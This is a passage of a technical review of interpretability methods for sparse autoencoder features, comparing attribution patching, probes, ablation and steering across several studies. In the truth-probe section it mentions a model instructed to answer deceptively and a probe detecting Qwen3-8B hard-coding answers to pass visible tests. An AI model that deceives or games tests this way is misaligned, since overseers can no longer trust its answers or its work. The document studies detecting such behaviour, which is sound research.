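Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. For a deletion, the estimate becomes

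$$M(f_i) - M(0) \approx f_i\,M'(f_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}f_i^2\,M''(f_i).$$

The new term accounts for how the gradient changes along the path and takes only one extra backward pass to compute. It doesn't help with $\min(z, 1)$ at $z = 3$, where the first and second derivatives are both zero. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth curve, which this one isn't, but a smooth curve that has levelled off causes much the same problem.

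They also offer a version that divides the path into steps and applies the correction at the start of each. With five steps from $z = 3$ down to 0, only the last step starts below $z = 1$, so the estimate is 0.6, which is closer to the true value of 1 but takes ten backward passes.

They tested the corrections mostly on attention heads, measuring the error in the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the single correction reduced the average error in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% of the range of true effects to 8.4%, and the five-step version reduced it to 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while the five-step version lowered it to 18.0%. With the same number of backward passes, the multi-step version did better than integrated gradients on two of nine tasks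 and roughly as well on the other seven.

Plain attribution may need much less correction for sparse autoencoder features. On the same task in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang compared it with exact patching for about 2,500 features at each of two layers and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996. The second-order term still cut the average error by more than 80%, but the errors were already very small, probably because changing a single feature alters the residual stream only slightly and a linear approximation is accurate for small changes. However, a few large effects can dominate these correlations, so they don't show that attribution ranks the many weak features correctly.

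In the latest proposal, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that on a given prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. To correct for this, they measure the exact effects of a small sample of neurons and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They also measure the exact effects of the neurons with the largest estimates.

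With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable. They made estimates of attention heads' average effects 75 to 79% more accurate on factual questions, but in one model they raised the error on the name task by 52%. Zhang and colleagues leave sparse features to future work.

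### Choosing features by gradient or by activation

If attribution finds the features that a model's answers depend on, deleting the top-ranked features should make the answers worse than deleting the most active ones does. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Input Activations* with a method they call GradSAE. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, and questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a short phrase from a passage of about 120 words.

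For each question, they ranked features by activation times gradient, averaged over all tokens, and kept those with a positive average. As a baseline, they ranked features by average activation alone. They then set the top $K$ features to zero at every token and checked whether the model's answer still exactly matched a reference answer. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the score started at 100%.

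| Features deleted | Exact match, top by activation | Exact match, top by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Deleting the ten lowest-ranked features left exact match at about 98% with either ranking. Shu and colleagues ran the later layers on the autoencoder's reconstruction, without the SAE error. Leaving out the error can't explain the drops, because every answer was still correct when they deleted only the lowest-ranked feature.

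The first row is the most relevant to claims about single features, since the rows for 10 to 30 features measure the effect of deleting a group. Deleting the feature with the highest estimated effect by gradient spoiled about one answer in five, compared with one in twenty for the most active feature. The model's answers therefore sometimes depend on one feature, at least when the deletion covers the whole text. In the other four-fifths of cases, deleting even the feature with the highest estimated effect did not change whether the answer matched.

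Ranking features by activation probably did badly here because the passage is much longer than the question. Activation averaged over all tokens mostly reflects what the passage is about, whichever question follows. For different questions about the same passage, the top half of the activation ranking overlapped by about 90%, compared with about 50% for the gradient ranking. Ranking by activation on the question or the last token alone might have done better.

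The gradient ranking also did better at other layers and in a second model. Deleting one feature at layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct lowered exact match to 65.7% with the gradient ranking and 88.6% with the activation ranking. Because all the original answers were correct, deletions could only lower the score, and the experiment can't show whether the model's wrong answers also depend on the same features.

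A feature that can disrupt an answer may still do little to produce a different one. Shu and colleagues replaced the top ten features for one question with the top ten from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases with the gradient ranking and 4.6% with the activation ranking.

### Counting the features that matter

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (May 2026), Sarkar and Deka used attribution to ask whether wider dictionaries, which contain more features, also contain more features that affect the output.

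They compared seven sparse autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 200 passages of general writing. The autoencoders had between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features, with a similar number active per token. They counted a feature as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000, and as causal if the absolute value of its activation times gradient, averaged over the text, exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 2% of the features in the narrowest autoencoder counted as causal, and used the same threshold for the others.

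As the dictionary became 64 times as wide, the number of firing features grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold (95% interval 3.86 to 4.91), from 328 to 1,427. The share of firing features above the threshold therefore fell from 2.1% to 0.6%.

| Dictionary width | Features above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
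| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

Sarkar and Deka take the gap as a sign that only a limited number of directions in the layer affect the output, and that wider dictionaries mostly add features outside those directions. But a fixed threshold on an average score also penalises rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens and has a score of 0.01 there, so its average over all tokens is 0.0001. If a wider dictionary splits it into ten features, each active on 0.1% of tokens with the same score, each has an average of 0.00001. A threshold of 0.00005 would keep the broad feature and exclude all ten narrow ones, although each matters just as much where it is active. Wider dictionaries tend to have narrower features, so the gap may partly reflect how rarely their features are active.

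The result also depends on the threshold. Sarkar and Deka decided in advance that the growth factor should stay below 10 for at least four of five thresholds, and they report that it did not. At a tenth of the chosen threshold, the count grew by a factor of 21.4, faster than the number of firing features. At three-tenths the factor was 12.3, and at the chosen threshold and above it was between 3.1 and 4.4. An appendix gives factors of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds down to a quarter of the chosen one, which is hard to reconcile with 12.3 at three-tenths. The safest conclusion is that the number of features with high average scores grew slowly.

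### Results that hold by construction

Several of the study's most striking figures follow from how it sets the threshold. Gemma-2-2B and the much larger Gemma-2-9B both had exactly 328 causal features because the threshold is set so that 2% of the 16,384 features pass. The count was also the same at all eight layers tested, since Sarkar and Deka set a new threshold for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 98% of firing features fell below the threshold because nearly every feature fires and only 2% of the dictionary passes.

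Sarkar and Deka acknowledge this and point to other evidence. When they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores, 336 features passed instead of 328. This suggests that the highest scores are similar in the two models, but the comparison includes only one dictionary width for the larger model.

The score needed to reach the top 2% fell by a factor of 20 between layer 1 and layer 23. Cho and colleagues found the opposite trend in Gemma, where deleting a feature lowered its own token most in late layers. The two results are compatible, because a late feature can strongly affect one token while barely changing the whole distribution.

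The estimate of the total number of causal directions is much weaker. Sarkar and Deka fitted the curve $N(m) = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-m/\tau})$ to the counts, where $m$ is the width and $\kappa$ is the level at which the count would stop growing. Because the count falls at first, they fitted the curve's two parameters to only the four widest dictionaries. The best fit was $\kappa \approx 1{,}990$, with a 95% interval of 0 to 4,225 by one method and 545 to 5,130 by another. Both intervals extend below the 1,427 features already above the threshold in the widest dictionary and above the layer's 2,304 dimensions, so they barely narrow down the total.

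The counts also show no sign of levelling off, since the last doubling in width nearly doubled the count, from 763 to 1,427. Dividing $\kappa$ by the layer's 2,304 dimensions doesn't remove any uncertainty, and the second interval becomes 0.24 to 2.2. Sarkar and Deka nevertheless consider this fraction more reliable, because two ways of fitting the curve gave 0.86 and 0.77.

A count of features also doesn't measure a number of dimensions, because several features can share a direction. The count reached 28,801, more than twelve times the number of dimensions, with a different set of dictionaries in which wider ones had more active features per token. Sarkar and Deka reasonably treat that series as confounded by sparsity, but it also shows how strongly the count depends on how many features are active.

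### The random-encoder control

Sarkar and Deka tested this dependence by replacing parts of the 16,384-feature dictionary. When they swapped the trained encoder for a random one and kept the trained decoder, the number of features above the threshold rose from 328 to 3,040. The random encoder made almost every feature fire, and any feature with a nonzero activation can get a nonzero score. They conclude that the trained encoder mainly keeps most features off.

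A high score doesn't show that a feature represents anything the model has learned. In the control, features with meaningless activations passed the threshold nine times as often as trained ones. This isn't necessarily an error in the gradient, since adding or removing a large random activation can change the output.

With the trained encoder and random decoder directions, 225 features still passed, or 69% of the original number, so much of the count doesn't require learned decoder directions either. Like the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, these controls show that part of a good result can come from the measurement itself.

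A test on a known task gave a better result. *Sparse Feature Circuits* had identified 56 features in one layer of Pythia-70M that help the model match verbs to their subjects. On prompts for that task, the top 5% of features by attribution included 55 of the 56, but on general text the top-ranked features included only about 4% of them. So attribution can pick out the features for a behaviour if the text involves that behaviour. The two results are not fully independent, though, because the original list also came from a gradient method.

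### Why three checks disagree

Sarkar and Deka compared their attribution scores with three kinds of intervention.

| Compared with | Rank correlation | Sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.84 | 1,000 features | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Zero-ablation | 0.36 | not reported | about 0.09 to 0.58 if 50 features |
| Mean-ablation | 0.19 | not reported | about −0.09 to 0.45 if 50 features |

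The paper's appendix gives a sample size only for exact patching. For zero-ablation it reports $p = 0.01$, which implies about 50 features given the correlation of 0.36. If both ablation checks used about 50 features, the difference between 0.36 and 0.19 could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why both are so far below 0.84.

Activation times gradient is the first-order estimate of a deletion's effect, so its low correlation with zero-ablation is surprising. The output measure, KL divergence from the intact model, may explain it. This divergence is zero in the intact run and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero for every feature. Sarkar and Deka's formula instead takes the gradient at a reference run and multiplies it by the difference between the two runs, which estimates the effect of moving from one run to the other. Zero-ablation starts from the intact model,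 where small edits change KL divergence roughly with the square of their size, so it can rank features differently.

Mean-ablation sets a feature's activation to its mean instead of to zero. If the activation is 2.0 and the mean is 1.9, zero-ablation lowers the activation by 2.0 and mean-ablation lowers it by only 0.1. A score that multiplies the gradient by 2.0 will therefore greatly overstate the effect of mean-ablation. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the activation and its mean would have been a fairer test.

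How they chose features could also have contributed. Most features in a random sample of 1,000 have very low scores, and a feature that is rarely active will rank low on almost any measure. This alone would produce a fairly high correlation. If the smaller samples contained only high-scoring features, they would have lacked this source of agreement. Sarkar and Deka don't report how well average activation alone predicts the exact effects, which would have shown how much the gradient adds.

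They also report that attribution and exact patching agreed in 98% of cases on whether a feature was above the threshold. But only about 2% of features are above it, so a rule that put every feature below the threshold would have agreed with exact patching about as often. The correlation of more than 0.95 between the two methods among the top 5% of features is better evidence, though 5% of the sample is only 50 features.

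These checks support using attribution to rank features for the intervention it estimates, but not as a general substitute for deletion. Kramár and colleagues use it only to choose candidates, which they then patch exactly, starting with the highest scores. For the 100-token text, checking the top 100 features would take 100 more runs instead of 30,000. They also patch random groups of the remaining components together to look for important ones that the ranking missed. If these groups have little effect, a large missed effect is unlikely, unless effects within a group cancel out.

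## What activation statistics can predict about an intervention

Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B puts a probability of 0.349 on "Turkish". Guo and colleagues deleted two features that a statistical test had linked to questions of this kind. Deleting the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Deleting the feature ranked 23rd of 39 raised it to 0.403, although it changed the model's internal state only a quarter as much. Gradient estimates came close to both results.

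The test, called FDFI, is meant to separate each feature's association with the output from those of correlated features. It uses only the features' activations and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Many methods for finding features use the same kind of data. Some correlate a feature's activation with the output, and others compare its average activation on two groups of prompts. Others train a linear probe, a regression that predicts the output from the model's internal activity. None of these methods needs a gradient or an intervention.

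The Turkey prompt is only an illustration. Guo and colleagues picked it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the features chosen by gradient to have the larger effect. Two other prompts from the same task gave smaller differences. Deleting the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462, and that of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629. Deleting the top-ranked feature changed neither probability by more than 0.001. The model's top answer stayed the same in every case.

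### Records that fit any effect

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On one prompt the state is $(0,\ 0)$ and the output is 0. On another the state is $(2,\ 0)$ and the output is 1. The rule $F = x_1/2$ fits both prompts, but so does $F = x_1/2 + t\,x_2$ for any value of $t$, because $x_2$ was zero both times. Adding 1 to $x_2$ would change the output by $t$, which could be 5, −5 or 0. No statistic computed from the states and outputs on these two prompts can narrow down $t$, because they are the same whatever $t$ is.

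Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $V$ be the span of the differences between observed states. If the average edit moves the state even partly outside $V$, the records are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign.

The proof assumes that if some rule is possible, the same rule plus any linear function is possible too. Someone who knew the output depended only on directions in $V$ could reject most of these alternatives. Knowing that the rule is smooth would not help, because adding a linear function doesn't make it less smooth.

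The result also applies only to predictions made from the records alone. The effect of an intervention can still be worked out from a language model's weights, which completely determine its rule and let anyone who has them compute the gradient. The proof shows that activation statistics can't guarantee a correct prediction of that effect, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead.

In the experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit fell outside $V$ for a typical feature. Much of this follows from the small groups of prompts. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens, and no group they evaluated had more than eleven prompts. Eleven states can differ in at most ten independent directions, while the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions at each position. A large and varied set of prompts would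 cover many more directions, and the proof would then rule out less.

### Where a probe goes wrong

A ranking of features doesn't predict how much the output will change. To get such a prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a probe for each feature with a single input, the score $d_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the residual-stream vector at the last position. The probe's slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(d_i \cdot h,\ \text{output})}{\mathrm{var}(d_i \cdot h)}.$$

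Multiplying $\beta$ by the average change that an intervention makes to the score gives the probe's prediction, $\rho$. They compared it with the attribution $\alpha$, which is the edit times the gradient, averaged over prompts. For a deletion, this is the activation-times-gradient estimate from the previous section, with a minus sign because it measures the change in the output rather than the loss. The difference between the two splits exactly into three terms:

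$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The term $s$ comes from curvature, $c$ from variables the probe leaves out, and $e$ from edits whose size varies with the model's sensitivity. The paper gives a small example of each term in which the other two are zero.

| Source of the gap | State | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
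| Omitted variable | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Varying edit | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the curvature case, the probe fits a straight line with slope 1 through the outputs at −1 and 1. The curve has a slope of $3x^2 = 3$ at both points, so a small push has three times the effect the probe predicts.

In the example of two identical numbers, the output depends only on $x_2$, but the probe uses only $x_1$. Because the two numbers rise together, the output is higher by 1 whenever $x_1$ is, so the probe predicts an effect of 1. Adding 1 to $x_1$ alone does nothing. The same would happen with two features that are always active together if later layers used only one of them, and autoencoders do sometimes spread a concept over several features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a similar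 problem for activations that differ between requests a model refuses and requests it accepts. An earlier layer may represent another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

Text positions can also be omitted variables. The probe uses activations from only the last position, but deleting a feature removes it everywhere it is active. If a feature is active only on earlier words, the probe predicts that deleting it will have no effect on the output.

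In the last case, deletion subtracts 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other. The slope of the output is 0 where $x = 0$ and 1 where $x = 2$, so the larger edit falls on the prompt where the output is sensitive to $x$. The attribution is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. The probe multiplies the average edit of −1 by its slope of 0.5 and gets −0.5. Steering by a fixed amount avoids this problem because the edit is the same on every prompt.

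However, the probe's prediction in that last case is correct. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and leaves it at 0 on the other, an average change of −0.5. The attribution is twice as large as the true effect because the curve flattens out as $x$ approaches zero. The three terms measure how far a probe is from the gradient, not how far it is from the result of a full-sized intervention. Only experiments can show whether the probe or the gradient predicts that result better.

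### Predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a published autoencoder at one layer near the middle of each model. Five of the eleven tasks required recalling facts, such as a country's capital or a person's occupation. The other six were giving antonyms, finding the last letter of a word, adding, subtracting, learning a pattern from two examples, and completing a sentence with the right name. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and took measurements on 1,755 others. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer, divided by its standard deviation within the task.

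The table gives the median size of the attribution as a share of the probe's slope, for steering with features that FDFI selected. The other columns compare predictions with the actual effects of deleting single features on single prompts. The error is the average absolute difference, in standard deviations.

| Model | Attribution as share of slope | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Error, gradient | Error, probe |
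|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's slope was typically about 20 to 35 times as large as the attribution. Noise in the slopes could inflate this ratio, so Guo and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations in which the true slopes equalled the attributions. The median attribution in these simulations was 7 to 23% of the slope, and every simulation gave a higher percentage than the real data. The evidence that the slope and the attribution differ in sign is weaker. They had opposite signs for 22 to 36% of the features, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Among 141 cases in which both were significantly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

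Guo and colleagues also steered with the features that had the steepest slopes, moving each by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and almost exactly the right size, while the slopes were about 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution was almost certain to succeed because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a thousandth of its value. The result confirms that the gradients were computed correctly and shows how badly the slopes fail, but it is weak evidence about interventions large enough to be useful.

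Deletion is a better test because it removes all of a feature's activity. The gradient was clearly better than the probe at predicting signs, but the probe's score of 17 to 35% exaggerates the difference. The probe scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last position. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, 29 to 37% of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction at or near zero. Almost all of these features were never active at the last position.

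Guo and colleagues also tried two probes that avoid this blind spot by averaging over the whole prompt. At most 2% of features then got a prediction of zero. But the predictions were still typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attributions, and they had the opposite sign about half the time in the Gemma models and about 16% of the time in Llama.

The gradient predicted the signs of effects better than their sizes. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models. The gradient also needed to come from the same prompt. When Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's gradient with the average gradient of the other prompts in its group, the error doubled in GPT-2 and nearly quadrupled in Llama, because the average does not capture how edits and sensitivity vary together.

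Attribution becomes unreliable for large edits. Guo and colleagues added each FDFI-selected feature's direction to the model's state, scaled to the highest activation they had recorded for that feature. The measured effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24% of features, depending on the model. At five times the highest activation, it differed by that much for 65 to 74% of features. The attribution was still closer to the measured effect than the probe's slope was in at least 95% of cases, but this is of little use when both are far off. Templeton and colleagues had made an even larger edit, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum.

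### Which ranking finds the strongest features?

Choosing features may require only the right ranking, not the exact size of each effect. Guo and colleagues compared rankings in 28 combinations of model and task, using only features that FDFI had already selected. They steered each feature by its highest recorded activation and checked which rankings put the most effective feature first. Attribution ranked it first in 16 combinations, the FDFI score in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. Random choice would have picked it in about 3.3.

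This is a hard test for FDFI because every candidate had already passed the FDFI filter. A score can separate useful features from the rest of the dictionary and still fail to rank the useful ones correctly. The attributions also had an advantage, since Guo and colleagues computed them on the same prompts they used for steering.

They removed that advantage in another comparison by choosing sets of up to ten features on some prompts and deleting them on others. In all 28 combinations, deleting the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's average log-probability more than deleting those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. The slope did especially badly. Deleting its sets changed the log-probability by at most 0.03 standard deviations on average in any model, compared with 0.3 to 2.2 for the attribution sets. It also made the smallest edits, possibly because features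 with steep slopes are rarely active on new prompts.

Attribution's advantage over FDFI's own sets is uncertain. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28 combinations, but in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had a larger effect, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Across all four models, attribution led by an average of 0.49, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44. In Gemma-2-2B, attribution was practically tied with a simple comparison of average activations.

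The attribution sets were likely to do well on this measure, because Guo and colleagues had chosen them to maximise the predicted size of the average change. A large change may make the right answer less likely. Adding up predictions for ten features can also give the wrong sign. On the Italy prompt, deleting the attribution set was predicted to raise the log-probability of "Italian" by 0.32 standard deviations, but it lowered it by 0.07.

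### The features behind a truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* studies a probe that reads the whole residual stream instead of one feature's score. The probe is a single direction $w$ at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and it separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False". They also measured how much each deletion changed the probe's reading.

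They chose the features in five ways:

- Alignment: the features whose decoder directions have the largest $|w \cdot d_i|$.
- Gradient: the features to whose activations the model's preference for "True" over "False" is most sensitive.
- Both: features that rank high on both of these lists.
- Mask: features that best reproduce the probe's readings when the selection takes their activations into account as well as their alignment.
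- Random: features drawn from the rest of the dictionary.

| Features deleted | Answers that switched | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Both | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as the features on both lists did, but switched half as many answers. A smaller edit can't explain why they switched fewer answers, because deleting them removed 13.9% of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7% for the features on both lists. Only 11% to 14% of the top features on one list were also at the top of the other, though this is far more than chance.

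The gradient list's weak result of 5.4% is not evidence against attribution, so it does not contradict Guo and colleagues. The list ignores how active a feature is. Suppose one feature has a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 0, and another has a gradient of 0.1 and an activation of 20. The gradient list ranks the inactive feature higher, although deleting it changes nothing. Attribution multiplies gradient by activation, which gives estimated effects of 0 and 2 and ranks the features correctly. The list also uses absolute gradients, so it can combine features that push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out when deleted together.

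The mask switched the most answers, even though its training used only activations and the probe's direction, with no gradients or outputs. Activation statistics therefore predicted the effect of an intervention fairly well in this case, because the probe's direction itself affects the answer. Removing the whole direction switched 18.1% of answers, and the mask's 16 features had nearly the same effect. If the direction had not affected the answer, the mask could have reproduced the probe's readings equally well while picking features with no effect.

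The deletions mostly biased the model towards answering "False". Deleting the features on both lists switched 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the features can't simply be what makes the model answer deceptively.

The sets ranked in the same order on new data, but the gap was smaller. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half, features on both lists switched 12.2% of answers. Features that ranked high only for alignment switched 8.5%, and random features switched 1.0%. All these results come from one layer of one model.

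The researchers also tried the method on a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B writes code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding the answers. The autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal, and the rest was in the SAE error. Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its classifications on the reconstruction, but almost none on the model's actual activations. A statistic computed on the reconstruction would have made these features look important to the probe when they were not.

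### Finding candidates

Guo and colleagues conclude that activation statistics are still useful for finding candidate features, but that any claim about an intervention needs evidence about that intervention. Other experiments fit this conclusion. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) selected 300 features that were often active and whose activations correlated with errors in a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. They deleted the features one at a time and measured calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Deleting a feature changed this error by 0.0125 percentage points on average, and by between −0.005 and 0.028 points for half of the features.

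Miao and colleagues contrast these changes with their own method's improvement of more than 15 points. But that method adjusts the model's answer probabilities directly, without changing its internal state, so the contrast doesn't show how single features compare with other internal edits.

The ranking of candidate features is also unreliable. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B with sets of 100 features chosen by four different activation statistics. When they kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100 on the list, some of the mixed sets steered better than the top 100. They drew 32 mixed sets for each comparison, so a few could have won by luck. The result shows that the top-ranked features aren't always the best set, but the ranking could still be informative.

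*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses activation statistics to choose features, then tests them by intervention. In each layer, it finds the feature whose activation correlates most with correct answers while the model is writing. It then amplifies these features and keeps only those that improve performance on separate validation questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 features passed for HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and 24 of 31 passed for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Only 5 of 31 passed for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that exam. In Gemma-2-2B, 7 of 25 passed for a test of social bias. Across these tests, the share of correlated features that helped ranged from about one in six to nearly nine in ten.

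Amplifying one well-correlated feature usually had little effect. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama also tried amplifying only the best-correlated feature across all layers of Gemma-2-2B. This raised the score on ambiguous questions in the bias test by 2.9 percentage points, but changed the scores on the seven other tests by less than one point each.

The control with random features makes correlation look more valuable than it is. Steering with the correlated features raised accuracy on MMLU by about 3 points, from 52% without steering to 55%. Steering with random features, one per layer, lowered it to 6%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the random features had probably stopped the model from giving valid answers at all.

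Activations can better predict an intervention's effect when researchers control what changes in the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images to give a driving model a reason to stop, and recorded how each feature's activation changed. It then amplified the features that had responded most, one at a time, and this tended to change the model's braking in the expected direction. Comparing two versions of the same image rules out many of the other variables that can create a correlation in ordinary data. But one edit can change several features together, and the model may use only some of them to decide when to brake.

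## Amplifying a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting a feature removes only the activation it already has, while steering can add any amount of the feature's direction at any position. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same feature.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one token of a ten-token text and 0 on the others, and never exceeds 5 in ordinary text. Let one logit at each position be $0.1z + \max(z-10,\ 0)$, where $z$ is the feature's activation there. Deleting the feature lowers the logit by 0.2 at the active token and changes nothing at the other nine. Adding 20 to the activation at every token raises the logit by 14 at the active token and by 12 at each of the others. Most of that increase comes from the second term, which is always zero in ordinary text. If the logit is $\min(z,\ 1)$ instead, deletion lowers it by 1 at the active token, while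 adding 20 there has no effect.

Miao and colleagues found this kind of mismatch. They ranked features by how much deleting each one hurt a model's calibration, then steered with the top 50 to 300. Steering did not improve accuracy or calibration and often made both worse. But the deletion effects were so small that the ranking may have been mostly noise.

Deleting a feature may not reveal its role if other features are redundant with it, which is why *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbots' personas, uses steering instead. The study acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal range. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the added vector often has to be about as long as the model's internal vector, or longer. The size of this edit is a more useful warning than the proof by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in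 *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same internal state as steering. Prompts can reach only a countable set of states, so even a tiny edit would almost always miss them.

### Input scores and output scores

The usual ways of choosing features to steer, which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes, rely mainly on what activates a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed one score for how well a feature's apparent output matches what activates it, and another for how well it matches the feature's effect. Both scores start from $L$, the feature's 20 top tokens under the logit lens:

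$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{intact}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

For the input score, $T$ contains the token that activates the feature most in each of 20 to 100 sentences. For the output score, they ran the model on the words "In my experience," with and without amplifying the feature. They amplified it by adding ten times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. In each run, $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token in $L$, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

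The rank hardly affects the output score. A token with probability $p$ can't rank lower than $1/p$, so the term with $r$ lowers $P$ by at most $1/|V|$, or about 0.000004 for Gemma's 256,000 tokens. In practice, the score is the highest probability that any of the 20 tokens reaches under amplification.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

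This separation follows partly from the definitions. To score high on both, a feature must respond to certain words and also make the model produce words from the same list next, but text rarely repeats a word immediately. A feature that responded to "contact" and promoted only "lenses" would have an input score of zero, even though its trigger and effect were both clear. One of the rare features with high scores on both, at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, responds to "contact", and amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses", a word further down the feature's list.

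Two features show the difference that the output score is meant to capture. One, at layer 8, has variants of "primary" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues amplified it after the words "She saw a". At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it mostly repeated "school". The other feature, at layer 22, has variants of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, while at a higher strength the model wrote only "hair".

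Arad and colleagues count the "primary" feature as a failure, but amplifying it made the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who wanted text about schools might have counted the sentence about a teacher as a success.

In a broader test, they generated 20 tokens after each of 50 openings and counted how often a feature's lens tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Since a feature's 20 lens tokens define both the score and the outcome, this mainly shows that an effect on one prompt often carries over to others. Using only features from later layers, without filtering by output score, raised the average to about 0.8.

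### Two comparisons on AxBench

A fairer test needs a target that doesn't come from the lens. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from the public labels of Gemma features, with 500 for each layer tested. A method must make the model work a given concept into its reply to an unrelated instruction. A judge model rates the reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

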